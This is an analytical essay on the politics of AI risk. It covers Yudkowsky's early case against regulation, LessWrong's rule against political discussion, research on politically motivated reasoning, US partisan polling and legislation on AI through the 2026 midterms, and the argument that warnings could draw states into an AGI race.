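The states avoided enforcing a bad theory by leaving companies to choose their own. A court can easily check whether a company has published a framework or reported an incident on time. But a company can do both and still build a dangerous AI, much as a programmer can write code that only looks modular. Yudkowsky was right that legislators would struggle to find a rule that a court could verify and that ensured safety. He expected them to respond with requirements that sounded strong and did nothing, but they chose modest ones that may do some good.

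He had described such a law himself in the 2008 chapter, which mentions legislation that would require researchers to publish their Friendliness strategies or penalize those whose AIs cause damage. He offered it as an example of what might be enough if no single AI could cause a catastrophe. If a single AI can, a framework on a company's website will not stop it, though an incident report might warn people in time to prevent the next step.

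These laws only partly test Yudkowsky's prediction, because he was predicting what frightened legislators would do and nobody wrote these laws in a panic. A law passed in the month after an AI killed thousands of people could be much cruder. Nonprofit groups worried about AI risk also helped to promote SB 53, which may be one reason it came out better than he expected. That counts against the advice to stay away from legislatures. Legislators were writing AI laws by 2025 anyway, so people who stayed silent left the drafting to others.

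### Whether restraint binds the careful first

The worry that regulation would favour careless developers has outlasted concern about Asimov's laws. In a comment on Grace's 2022 essay, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote that attempts to slow AI would probably penalize safety-conscious developers most. If a campaign persuaded the public to demand limits on computing power for AGI companies, for example, the limits might bind the companies that have AGI safety teams and miss those that scoff at the idea of AGI and describe their products as powerful tools.

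Regulation lets a careless company overtake a careful one only if the extra delay it imposes on the careful company is longer than that company's lead. If the careful company is one year ahead, a rule that delays both by three years leaves it in front. If the rule delays the careful company by three years and the careless one by only one, the careless company finishes a year ahead.

Legislators can reduce the difference by ignoring what companies say about themselves. SB 53 applies to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, whether its developer calls it AGI or a tool. The existing laws may even work against the effect Shah feared. Several leading companies had published safety frameworks before any state required them, so the duty to publish adds little work for them and falls hardest on a large company that had no framework. But Shah was talking about limits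 on computing power, which would burden every company far more and so give companies a much stronger reason to escape them.

His argument is strongest against voluntary restraint and social stigma, because these affect only people who care. It is also strong against laws that don't apply abroad. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a formal model of two rival states, pausing serves a state's own interests best once the risk of catastrophe is high enough. That gives some reason to hope that the gap left by national laws could close, though a state that underestimates the risk would still go ahead.

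Grace questioned whether it would help much if the careful developer won. If nobody is close to knowing how to make a powerful AI safe, a careful company that finishes first will lose control of it too, and everyone would have been better off with more time. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expected in 2001 that a group with the right theory could apply it with little extra effort. The more effort safety takes, the greater the careful developer's disadvantage, even without regulation, which is an argument for rules that require that effort from every developer.

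However, delay also carries risks. Shah also objected that a pause builds up an overhang, a stock of better chips and methods that would let a later project advance very suddenly. The 2008 chapter makes a similar point with a joking "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.

A lone hacker still cannot build the most advanced AI. In March 2001 Yudkowsky put the speed of a single chip at about a billion operations per second, and the best AI chips are now about a million times faster. He was right that chips would get much faster, but the leading developers have used that speed to train ever larger systems, on so many chips at once that only very rich organizations can compete. For now, a government that wants to restrain the most advanced AI has only a few companies to deal with, and they are easy to find.

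But the cost of matching any given system keeps falling, because chips get cheaper and programmers find more efficient methods. Some years after legislators set a limit that only giant companies could reach, a small group may be able to build something just as dangerous while staying far below it. Hibbard's number went out of date in the opposite way, because it came to cover ordinary machines. SB 53 allows for the problem by requiring California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, but the legislature would have to vote again to change them.

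## The rule against arguing politics on LessWrong

Yudkowsky's case against regulation was mostly about what legislators would do to AI, though he had also remarked in 2001 that politics would slow work on the theory of Friendly AI. His 2007 essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer* is about what politics does to the people who argue about it. The essay doesn't discuss AI risk, but it gave LessWrong one of its best-known rules of conduct. It also suggests a reason not to campaign about AI, since a campaign might turn the danger into a partisan issue, and people would then stop thinking clearly about it.

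### What Yudkowsky advised

Yudkowsky argued that among our ancestors, being on the wrong side of a political dispute could get a person killed, and that people still argue about the minimum wage with instincts suited to those stakes. He said that once people know which side they are on, they feel they must support all of its arguments and attack all of the other side's. "Arguments are soldiers," he wrote, so criticizing a bad argument for your own side feels like stabbing your soldiers in the back. He thought that people who weigh evidence evenhandedly as scientists could turn into "slogan-chanting zombies" on an issue with party positions, but he offered no data for any of these claims.

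Yudkowsky's advice was mainly for people who teach reasoning. One of his examples was a standard puzzle in AI research about drawing conclusions from conflicting rules. Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so was he a pacifist? Yudkowsky suspected that the puzzle mostly distracted readers and made Republicans feel unwelcome in the field. He advised writers to take their examples from outside current politics, and to use a historical example such as Louis XVI in the French Revolution if their point was about politics itself.

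Eliezer Yudkowsky called politics an important domain to which individuals should apply their rationality, and wrote, "I'm not saying that I think we should be apolitical." He said writers could discuss attempts to ban evolution from schools, as long as they didn't blame the whole Republican Party. By that standard, a LessWrong user could have discussed a bill to regulate AI if they left out digs at the party that had proposed it.

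### How the advice became a rule

The essay first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for. When LessWrong opened in 2009, its *About Less Wrong* page listed the essay first among its sample posts. The forum's wiki condensed the essay into a summary, which a 2011 repost reproduces. For those who "must talk about politics," the summary recommends using examples from the distant past. It notes only in parentheses that this advice is for teaching rationality, so a hurried reader could think it advises against talking about politics at all.

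In January 2012 the user thomblake complained in *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer* of "unintentional creep" in the rule. He thought Yudkowsky had wanted only less inflammatory examples, but users now downvoted posts simply for being political. Another user said a vocal part of the forum considered even feminism, the purpose of juries, and the merits of democracy off limits.

Several people agreed with thomblake about the essay but preferred the stricter rule. One warned that users would start labeling each other Blue or Green (Yudkowsky's stand-ins for political parties) and that these labels would distort discussions of everything else. *Political topics attract participants* (2015) added that political threads draw in newcomers with worse habits of debate, so a forum could decline even if its existing members stayed reasonable.

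The rule always allowed some political discussion. In 2017 LessWrong's *Frontpage posting and commenting guidelines* quoted the essay and asked users to keep "hot-button political issues" to a minimum on the front page, but let them write about anything on their personal blogs. During the pandemic a moderator exempted one writer's COVID-19 posts from the usual guidelines because the news was urgent, as the comments on *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples* (2021) explain. LessWrong now asks people to read a set of essays before they discuss politics, and warns that posts about recent news will get little visibility (*LessWrong Political Prerequisites*).

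### Pulling the rope sideways

The second sample post on the 2009 page, *Policy Tug-O-War* (Hanson, 2007), was for people who did want to change policy. Robin Hanson imagined each policy question as a separate dimension. There are thousands or millions of these dimensions, but most debate concerns only a few, such as whether taxes should be higher. He cited the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who had found that a single dimension explains 85% of the variation in votes in the US Congress.

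Hanson compared these few dimensions to the ropes in a tug-of-war. Someone who grabs one end will hardly move the rope, because so many people are pulling the other way. They also have little reason to be confident about which way it should go. Hanson advised pulling the rope sideways. Few people will resist, and few will have considered the idea before, so the reformer has a better chance of finding an improvement. On taxes, for example, a reformer could leave the overall rate alone and ask whether this year's tax should depend on last year's income.

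This advice favors obscure technical proposals over mass campaigns. A mass campaign has to win over people who have never thought about the subject. Hanson expected such people to ask which existing side a proposal helps, and to distrust it if they couldn't tell. A few experts who want to change what chip factories must record might avoid that question because hardly anyone would notice them. Hanson admitted that a sideways proposal has more trouble gaining support and attention.

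That drawback is serious for AI risk. A sideways pull meets little resistance only while nobody has much to lose, and a halt to AGI would cost some companies a fortune. Those companies would fight it even if neither party had taken a position, and its supporters would then need more people than a quiet approach can recruit.

But Hanson's advice could also support early political action. In 2007 neither American party had a position on AGI, so people worried about it could have approached legislators before the parties took opposing sides. One LessWrong user made nearly this point in 2009, suggesting that political action might do the most good on subjects like existential risk, where few people were pushing for either side.

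### From the rule to AI risk

Nobody seems to have set out the full argument from Yudkowsky's essay to silence about AI, but it would need three premises:

1. Political identity damages people's judgment.
2. A campaign ties a question to a political identity.
3. People can't work well on a question that has become tied to an identity.

The best-known evidence that political identity damages judgment came years after the essay. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, showed 1,111 American adults a table of made-up results and asked what it meant. Some saw results for a skin cream, and others for a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of the gun version:

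| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Many people conclude from the table that gun control increases crime, because the number 223 stands out. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, so the table favors gun control. The experimenters could reverse the right answer by swapping the column headings.

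59% of the participants got it wrong. With the skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better, and politics made no meaningful difference. With the handgun ban, people did better when the right answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated this advantage at 25 percentage points for people who scored low on a test of numerical skill and 45 points for those who scored high. The skilled participants seemed to do the harder calculation mainly when the obvious answer was unwelcome. This result was alarming for a forum devoted to better reasoning because it suggested that skill at reasoning could make partisanship worse.

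That part of the result has held up badly. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists six papers that failed to replicate it, three with mixed results, and one successful replication by an independent team in Australia. Kahan and Peters replied that the failures might come from small, unrepresentative samples. *Key Insight* (2017), on the blog of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether Ballarini and Sloman's failed attempt was a convincing replication. The complaint about samples was reasonable, since a small experiment can easily miss a real effect.

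Stagnaro and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, after checking with one of the original researchers that the sample was good enough. They used five topics, including gun control and immigration. People with more numerical skill did better whether or not they liked the answer, and skill made no difference to the political gap. On gun control, the gap was 19 points in the less skilled half of the sample and 2 in the more skilled half, the reverse of the original pattern, though this could be due to chance.

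Across all five topics, people were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, and most of this gap remained after the researchers accounted for what people already believed about the topic. The gap may not appear on every divisive subject. Maguire, Persson and colleagues found no sign of it in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), in which 1,114 people read similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

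So political identity seems to damage judgment, but modestly and not always. These experiments may understate the problem Yudkowsky had in mind, because the participants answered alone, with no allies watching for disloyalty.

The claim that a campaign ties a question to an identity is weaker. Kahan and colleagues write that very few factual questions ever become symbols of group identity. Americans aren't split by party over antibiotics, for example, or over the health risk of cell phone radiation, even though activists have warned about that risk for decades. A campaign probably needs something more to divide the parties, such as leaders from one side or an opponent that the other side wants to protect. Staying silent doesn't guarantee that a subject will stay out of politics either, since politicians can take it up without encouragement, as both American parties have now done with AI.

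Even after a question has become partisan, some people can still work on it well. Kahan and colleagues explain that being wrong about climate change doesn't harm an ordinary citizen, because one person's opinion won't affect the climate, but a citizen who disagrees with their friends about it may lose them. An engineer who is wrong about whether a safety technique works is more likely to find out. Climate scientists kept measuring the warming while the parties fought over it. Legislators are in a worse position, since they can lose their seats by siding with the other party. The risk of politicization is therefore a better reason for caution if you want a law than if, like Yudkowsky, you want a technical theory, though it could still hurt researchers who depend on public money.

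### Objections from inside the forum

LessWrong began with a temporary ban on discussing AGI. The first complaint about the rule against politics came in May 2009, the day after that ban ended. In *The mind-killer*, a user called ciphergoth asked why there was so little discussion on the forum about saving the world, and blamed both the AGI ban and the avoidance of politics. He wrote that anyone could do very little about existential risk without changing the decisions of public servants, businesses or large numbers of people, and that all of this was politics.

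Hal Finney answered that very few people are in a position to cause political change, and that most interest in politics resembles interest in sports. Another user argued that small groups of good thinkers had sometimes improved the world without much politics, and mentioned Louis Pasteur's germ theory and whoever had persuaded doctors to wash their hands. Handwashing is a poor example, because Ignaz Semmelweis showed in the 1840s that it saved mothers' lives, but most doctors ignored him until after his death.

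Rob Bensinger objected to the slogan "politics is the mind-killer" more than to the rule. In *Politics is hard mode* (Bensinger, 2014), he proposed replacing it with "hard mode", a term from video games, because it implies that the difficulty of politics is a matter of degree and that people can get better at it. He thought that calling someone "mind-killed" merely insulted them. He also worried that the slogan would drive away people with the connections and skills to handle political trouble when it came.

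He quoted Miri Mogilevsky's objection that people who follow Yudkowsky's advice to apply rationality to politics individually have to reason about politics without help from others who are trying to reason well. Yudkowsky replied that he did not object to discussing a local community's problems, and that "national politics as seen on TV" would often have been a better phrase for what he meant. That phrase hardly covered AI risk in 2014, so the rule, as he explained it, gave people little reason to avoid discussing AI policy.

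The rule's defenders had a good reply to Bensinger. One commenter wrote that players who lose a video game know they have lost, but people who reason badly about politics can spend their whole lives thinking everyone else is wrong. Scott Alexander thought LessWrong was "massively at risk of falling in love with politics". On his own blog, posts he tagged as ones he would regret writing, usually political rants, typically got about 16,000 views each, roughly five times as many as posts on rationality.

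Bensinger's and Mogilevsky's objections together suggest a larger drawback of the rule, that a community that avoids politics will be bad at it when it needs a law. Carrick Flynn's 2022 run for Congress in Oregon is some evidence for this. Flynn had worked on AI policy at FHI, and he lost the Democratic primary by a wide margin even though a group funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million to help him. But newcomers with rich backers often lose, and arguing about elections on a forum would not have taught anyone to win one. Alexander made a similar point in 2014, saying that if the community wanted people who could handle conflict, he would look for business managers, sports captains and people with nonprofit experience before people who liked politics.

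### Whether the rule affected AI policy

The rule clearly changed what people posted on LessWrong, but there is much less evidence that it changed what anyone did about AI policy. Yudkowsky had made his main arguments against regulation in 2001, before he wrote the essay, and in his 2008 chapter he objected to political strategies because they need too many people and take too long. No published memo or minutes seem to show the Singularity Institute rejecting a policy because politics makes people reason badly.

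Users also treated AI policy as open to discussion. One defender of the rule wrote in 2012 that the forum could discuss a bill to regulate Friendly AI research if Congress were considering one. In the thread about sabotage that year, people argued openly about regulation and public campaigns. More recent posts that link to the essay include one on making a conservative case for AI alignment and another on what Washington thinks of AGI.

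The evidence that the rule had some influence is ciphergoth's first-hand complaint and the kind of people the rule attracted. A forum that discourages political talk will tend to lose people who enjoy it, which is what the rule's defenders wanted. Some of those people might have considered legislation before mathematical research. Because LessWrong brought many people into work on AI risk, the rule could have made the field less political without anyone citing it in a decision. Nobody can measure this effect, since the people who would have argued for a different approach never joined.

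## Whether AI risk became a partisan question

If the argument for keeping quiet is right, campaigning about AI risk will eventually make it one party's cause. Groups in the United States have lobbied, protested and backed candidates over AI risk for several years, so there is now some evidence on whether this has happened.

AI risk would count as partisan if Democratic and Republican voters held clearly different views of it, if their legislators voted differently on it, or if people judged claims about it by who was making them. The subject of the disagreement also matters, because the parties could disagree about data centers (buildings full of chips in which companies train and run AI) without disagreeing about the risk of extinction.

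### What voters think

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned, more excited, or equally concerned and excited. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned. By June 2025, in a sample of 5,023 adults, the figures were 50% and 51%, as Anderson and Bishop report in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). A Republican president who favored rapid AI development took office between the two surveys, and some voters in each party were probably following their leaders.

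Later polls found Democrats more hostile to AI than Republicans. According to The Washington Times (2026), the Axios Harris poll found that the two parties viewed AI companies similarly in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had almost no favorable view of them and Republicans had become more favorable. The Greek Courier (2026) reported a poll of voters, taken in late February and early March, that showed a similar split over AI itself.

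But people who dislike AI don't necessarily disagree with others about what the government should do. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a 2025 Gallup survey on safety rules, and the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, on government review of new models. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports on a survey of 1,330 adults in which those with jobs said whether they feared for their jobs. Anderson and Bishop's figures on trust come from a separate Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025.

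| Share of each party who | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| view AI negatively | 56% | 33% | 23 | The Greek Courier |
| have little or no trust in the US to regulate AI effectively | 56% | 38% | 18 | Anderson and Bishop |
| are somewhat or very worried about losing their job or hours to AI | 50% | 32% | 18 | The Brighter Side of News |
| support a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release | 76% | 64% | 12 | Miami Herald |
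| want rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 9 | Public Citizen |

The parties differ most in how they feel about AI and least over safety rules, which large majorities of both support. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) calls partisan differences on oversight negligible. That slightly understates a 12-point gap, but legislators of either party who voted for such rules would have the support of most of their own voters.

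The gap in trust probably has more to do with who was president than with AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, based on a February 2026 survey, describes the Democrats' greater doubt as a reversal. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, compared with 36% of all voters.

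Few of these polls asked about extinction. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Support for the standards was too high for the parties to be deeply split on them. If Republicans made up 30% of the sample, more than half of them must have supported the standards, even if everybody who didn't was a Republican. A larger party split is possible on the threat to human survival, because fewer people were concerned about it.

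By the spring of 2026, neither party had a clear advantage with voters on AI. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters that April, 51% said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said the Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error. The Democrats' position had improved by September, when Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found independents siding with them on AI. However, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on another poll, said that Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI.

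### Votes and vetoes

California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill, came directly out of the campaign about AI risk, since the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. Democrats hold large majorities in both houses of the state legislature, and the bill passed by 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Its most effective opponents were also Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, and several other members of Congress from California opposed it. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Elon Musk, who was campaigning for Donald Trump at the time, supported the bill.

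New York's RAISE Act had wider support. In June 2025 it passed the Assembly 119 to 22 and the Senate 58 to 1. Republicans hold about a third of the Senate's seats, so most of them must have voted for it.

In Congress the main fight was over pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The vote was 215 to 214, with no Democrats in favour. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, then said she had not known about the ban and would have voted against the bill because of it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

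The Senate was less united than that vote makes it look. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the push for the ban, voted to remove it once he saw it would lose. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had agreed to a compromise with him but abandoned it because she thought it would leave children and musicians unprotected from technology companies. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass a ban through the annual defense bill and failed. In December, despite objections from Republican governors such as Ron DeSantis of Florida, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

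Republicans therefore opposed each other over pre-emption at least as fiercely as they opposed Democrats, and the same was true of new federal rules in 2026. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the lack of consensus partly to Trump's continued opposition to regulation. But on the same day Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Josh Hawley, a conservative populist from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only action Congress could plausibly take before the election was a weak measure on electricity costs.

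Congress has held few votes on AI safety, so members' statements are a useful supplement. *Newsweek* used both votes and public statements to score every member from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that the parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They were far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. The House figure is less reliable, because an AI model did the first round of grading and Amram checked the House members less carefully than the senators.

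Some alliances include people well outside the center of each party. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Transformer reports that Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, met with Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026. Sanders now wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

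Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes a House caucus on AI safety founded by three more moderate members, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Whitesides calls the choice between doing nothing and banning AI a false one, which puts him at odds with Sanders as much as with Trump.

### The money in the 2026 midterms

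Companies with a stake in AI spent heavily on the November 2026 election, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. Its main rival, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and supports stronger safeguards. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, notes that each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, which suggests that donors on neither side saw one party as their ally.

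The networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally from his defeat. Bores later said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept.

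After that, Leading the Future became cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. In close races, it spent the most on supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina: between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, by different counts. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

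Public First also supported candidates in both parties, with mixed results. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the network spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado who lost his seat. The network also spent $960,000 on the primary campaign of Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican who later lost to a Democrat, and $263,000 on that of Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska who won.

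These results are limited evidence of what voters thought of AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*), so anyone who backed Republicans in close races was likely to do badly whatever voters thought of AI. *Newsweek* found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were AI boosters, but that count means little without the share of boosters among those who kept their seats.

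Data centers did matter to the campaign. Democrats and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against them, nearly twice the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on all House and Senate races. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) found that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and seven in ten Americans in a Gallup survey that May opposed having one in their community. Unless nearly all of those measures were in Democratic areas, many Republicans must have voted against data centers too. Politicians are probably more divided over them than voters are.

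### Judging the warning by who gives it

To test directly whether people judge AI risk by the messenger, researchers could show them the same warning and randomly vary whether Sanders or Hawley had signed it. No published experiment seems to have done this with a warning about extinction. But there is plenty of evidence that opponents want people to judge the messenger.

"Doomer" is the most common label for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. The word makes a prediction sound like a mood, so a listener can dismiss the prediction without asking whether it is true. Sriram Krishnan used it for the whole movement after the attack on Altman's home, but people who take AI risk seriously use it too. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay that supports regulating AI, warns that "doomer messaging pushes people away". It criticizes Yudkowsky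 for writing in *TIME* that countries should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large AI training runs. The essay's author found his logic sound and his premises at least plausible, but thought he had done almost nothing to lead an ordinary reader to his conclusion.

People who want fewer AI rules and people who want stricter ones have both accused AI companies of regulatory capture. The charge is that companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Andrew Ng made it against large technology companies in 2023. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky who wants Congress to be tougher on the industry, made a similar complaint in December 2026, after Anthropic's chief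 executive, Dario Amodei, promised to push for strong AI laws. Massie wrote that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and pay for the politicians who pass them.

Effective altruism also attracts suspicion. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. Its reputation suffered badly when Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its largest donors, was convicted of fraud in 2023. Transformer quotes a former Biden official who told *Politico* that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while the left in Washington thinks they "are the devil". Andreessen has dismissed effective altruists' efforts to publicize AI risk as "propaganda" paid for with dark money. Critics on the left have argued since at least 2023 that talk of extinction advertises AI companies' products and distracts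 from harm that AI already does.

Some of this distrust is reasonable. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher at METR, said that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something had gone wrong. But each side suspects that concern about AI risk belongs to the other, so it is not yet a partisan cause.

One midterm advertisement came closer to real politicization. In Kansas, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future praised AI and warned that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, another prominent left-wing politician, would try to regulate it "for their benefit". The group was asking viewers to judge regulation by who wanted it. It spent only $81,000 in the state, and its candidate lost to a Democrat.

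### Climate change and the ozone layer

Climate change shows that early agreement between the parties may not last. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries, a vote almost as lopsided as the one on pre-emption. In the late 1990s Gallup found that about half of each party thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans did. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president that year, still promised to limit emissions. In 2022 the largest climate law in American history passed without any Republican votes.

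Protecting the ozone layer, by contrast, never became a lasting test of party loyalty. Scientists warned in the 1970s that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the layer, and campaigners took up the cause. In 1988 the Senate voted 83 to 0 to approve the treaty limiting the chemicals, which Ronald Reagan, a Republican who disliked regulation, also supported. The issue likely stayed nonpartisan in part because a few companies made the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, had endorsed international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes.

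Public alarm accompanied both climate change and AI, so it can't explain why only climate change divided the parties. The cost of the remedy, and who would pay it, explains more. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that stopping climate change means rebuilding much of the world's machinery, and predicts that AI safety measures will cost a trivial amount by comparison. It adds that many people in AI admit the danger, whereas for decades few in the fossil fuel industry did. This contrast holds for disclosure laws such as SB 53, which some AI companies support. A pause of several years would be much more like giving up oil, because it would threaten the main business of some of the world's richest companies.

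The partisan split over climate change also took about a decade to develop, and AI became a major issue in American campaigns only in 2026. From January 2027 a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president who has opposed binding rules, though he has signed voluntary commitments with AI companies. Each bill he vetoes will give Republicans a reason to defend his position.

### How much the warnings contributed

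By December 2026, AI as a whole was becoming a partisan issue in the United States, but disagreement about catastrophic risk was greater within each party than between the two. Sanders disagreed with Newsom about it, and Hawley disagreed with Trump.

Campaigns about AI risk seem to account for only a small share of the partisan feeling about AI, though nobody can measure it exactly. If they had caused most of it, the parties should differ most over safety, but voters differ more over jobs and members of Congress differ more over data centers. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, told *Newsweek* that the midterms were about "costs and corruption", and that voters resented paying higher electricity bills while data center builders got tax breaks. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. Blackburn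 abandoned the compromise on pre-emption mainly because of child safety.

People worried about AI risk had a much larger part in the industry's decision to organize. The bills that Leading the Future was set up to fight include those they had written or promoted, and Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the industry's super PACs as trying to punish lawmakers who push state rules. This backlash cost Bores a seat in Congress if the advertising decided the race, but it came from companies protecting their business and willing to pay politicians of either party to help.

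AI risk could still become a partisan question if it becomes associated with the movement against data centers. That movement is an obvious ally for campaigners who want a pause. It is far larger than theirs, and Democratic politicians have already taken it up. If Republican voters come to see warnings about extinction as one more argument against data centers that their president wants, their support for safety rules, which was 79% in 2025, may fall.

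## The argument that warnings would draw states into a race

People who feared a race worried that a government would respond to warnings by quickly building AGI itself. A general who hears that a machine may soon outthink everyone on Earth might conclude that his own country should own it. This fear differed from the concern that a party split might keep a legislature from doing anything about AI.

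The argument for keeping quiet needs four premises:

1. Government officials do not yet take AGI seriously.
2. A warning that convinces them of the danger also convinces them that AGI would give its owner decisive power.
3. Officials who believe this will try to build AGI before their rivals do, and will not hold back or seek an agreement.
4. A race that starts earlier, or between more hostile rivals, leaves less time and care for safety.

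Few people supposed that governments would overlook AGI forever, so the argument is mainly that a warning does harm by starting the race sooner. If officials would have noticed AGI in 2025 anyway, a warning that convinces them in 2015 takes away ten years of safety research, while one that convinces them in 2024 takes away only one. Someone who doubts that the research will succeed has less reason to protect that time, though a later catastrophe is still better than an earlier one.

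People fear AGI because it would be extremely capable, and they can't explain the fear without describing the capability. A warning about AGI can therefore also give states a reason to want it, whereas a warning about asbestos gives nobody a reason to want more asbestos.

Officials do seem to have paid AGI little attention before 2014. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, recalls that strategists and military experts could laugh at AI futurists until quite recently. That had changed by the 2020s. An Army major wrote a master's thesis at the Command and General Staff College on superintelligence as a military revolution (Hopkins 2022, *Singularity Race*). A think tank with close ties to the Pentagon later helped commission RAND and Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Anyone who uses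 the argument today therefore needs a different first premise, perhaps that officials take AGI seriously but not yet seriously enough to race at full speed.

### From a NASA symposium to West Point

The novelist and mathematics professor Vernor Vinge described much of the reasoning long before anyone used it to argue for silence. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that work toward it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Vinge argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that outlawing such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

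Vinge argued that prevention is futile, but he didn't suggest that telling governments about the danger would make it worse. He gave the paper in 1993 at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research center, so at least one government agency paid for a warning about superhuman AI, and no race followed. Officials evidently have to believe a warning before they act on it.

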